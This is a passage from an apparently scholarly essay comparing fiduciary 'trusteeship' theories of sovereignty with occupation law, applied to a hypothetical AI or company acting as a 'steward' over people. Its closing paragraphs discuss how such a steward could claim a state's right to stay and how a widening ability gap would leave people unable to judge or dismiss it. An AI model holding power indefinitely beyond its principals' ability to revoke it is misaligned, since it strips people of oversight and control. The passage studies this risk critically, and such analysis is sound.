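Lawyers usually ask how to restrain a sovereign that already exists. In a review of Criddle and Fox-Decent's work, Frédéric Mégret observes that they instead put the duty to behave in a certain way before the power. On their theory, a ruler that ignores the duty is not a lawful ruler. The theory answers a steward that claims to have taken its power from nobody better than occupation law does, because the duty does not depend on where the power came from.

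Eyal Benvenisti, who criticised Blum's argument about the West Bank, extends the idea to outsiders. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2013), he compares the old view of sovereignty to owning a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, but thinks today's states are more like families in flats in a crowded building. In *AJIL Symposium*, Benvenisti (2013) gives three reasons why governments owe duties to foreigners: peoples cannot run their own lives if other countries' decisions shape them, all individuals have equal moral worth, and states claim exclusive use of parts of an earth that belongs to everyone.

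The duties he derives are deliberately small. A state should take foreigners' interests into account, give them a voice in decisions that affect them, and accommodate them when doing so requires no sacrifice, or even some sacrifice in a catastrophe. These duties hold whether or not other states do the same, so a steward with no equals could not use the lack of reciprocity as an excuse.

The International Court of Justice used similar language in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which described present generations as "trustees of humanity". According to Völkerrechtsblog, the court treated the principle behind the phrase as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a separate source of obligations. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) argues that the opinion supports his theory in several ways, including by rejecting the view that states' responsibilities are purely domestic.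 Even on his reading, the opinion is about states and greenhouse gases, so it would not be grounds for suing a company for breach of trust.

Fox-Decent and Dahlman, in *Sovereignty as Trusteeship and Indigenous Peoples*, acknowledge that a trusteeship model of sovereignty helped colonial governments pursue paternalistic policies, and ask whether it can be rescued. Benvenisti notes that the European powers that divided Africa at Berlin in 1885 also claimed to care about the well-being of its inhabitants. He answers that his version only limits power and gives nobody a right to intervene abroad. He also uses this history to defend the word "trusteeship." People should not trust their trustees, he writes, and because trustees are suspect, they have to prove that they serve the beneficiaries. He considers "stewardship" an even worse term because it lacks the history that would put people on their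 guard, and this objection also applies to "AI steward."

Fiduciary theory and occupation law overlap, and Criddle (2019), in *Fiduciary Principles in International Law*, finds fiduciary principles in the law of military occupation. They differ most over when power ends. Fiduciary theory better explains the protection of persons, the duty to report and the rule against judging one's own case, because a guardian owes all three to the ward. It is much weaker on temporary tenure and respect for existing law, because a state that serves its people well may govern them indefinitely and change its laws whenever its legislature likes. If the company counts as a "statelike actor", it takes on a state's duties, but it could also claim a state's right to stay. Under occupation law, an occupant gains no such right, however well it behaves.

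Fiduciary theory also requires someone who can dismiss the fiduciary. Rost points out that the arrangement must remain revocable and the beneficiaries must be able to judge how well it is working, and a large gap in ability between them and the steward threatens both. In Kant's account, parents lose their authority when the child grows up. But people living under an AI that keeps improving would never catch up with it, so a duty modelled on parenthood would never by itself require the steward to leave.
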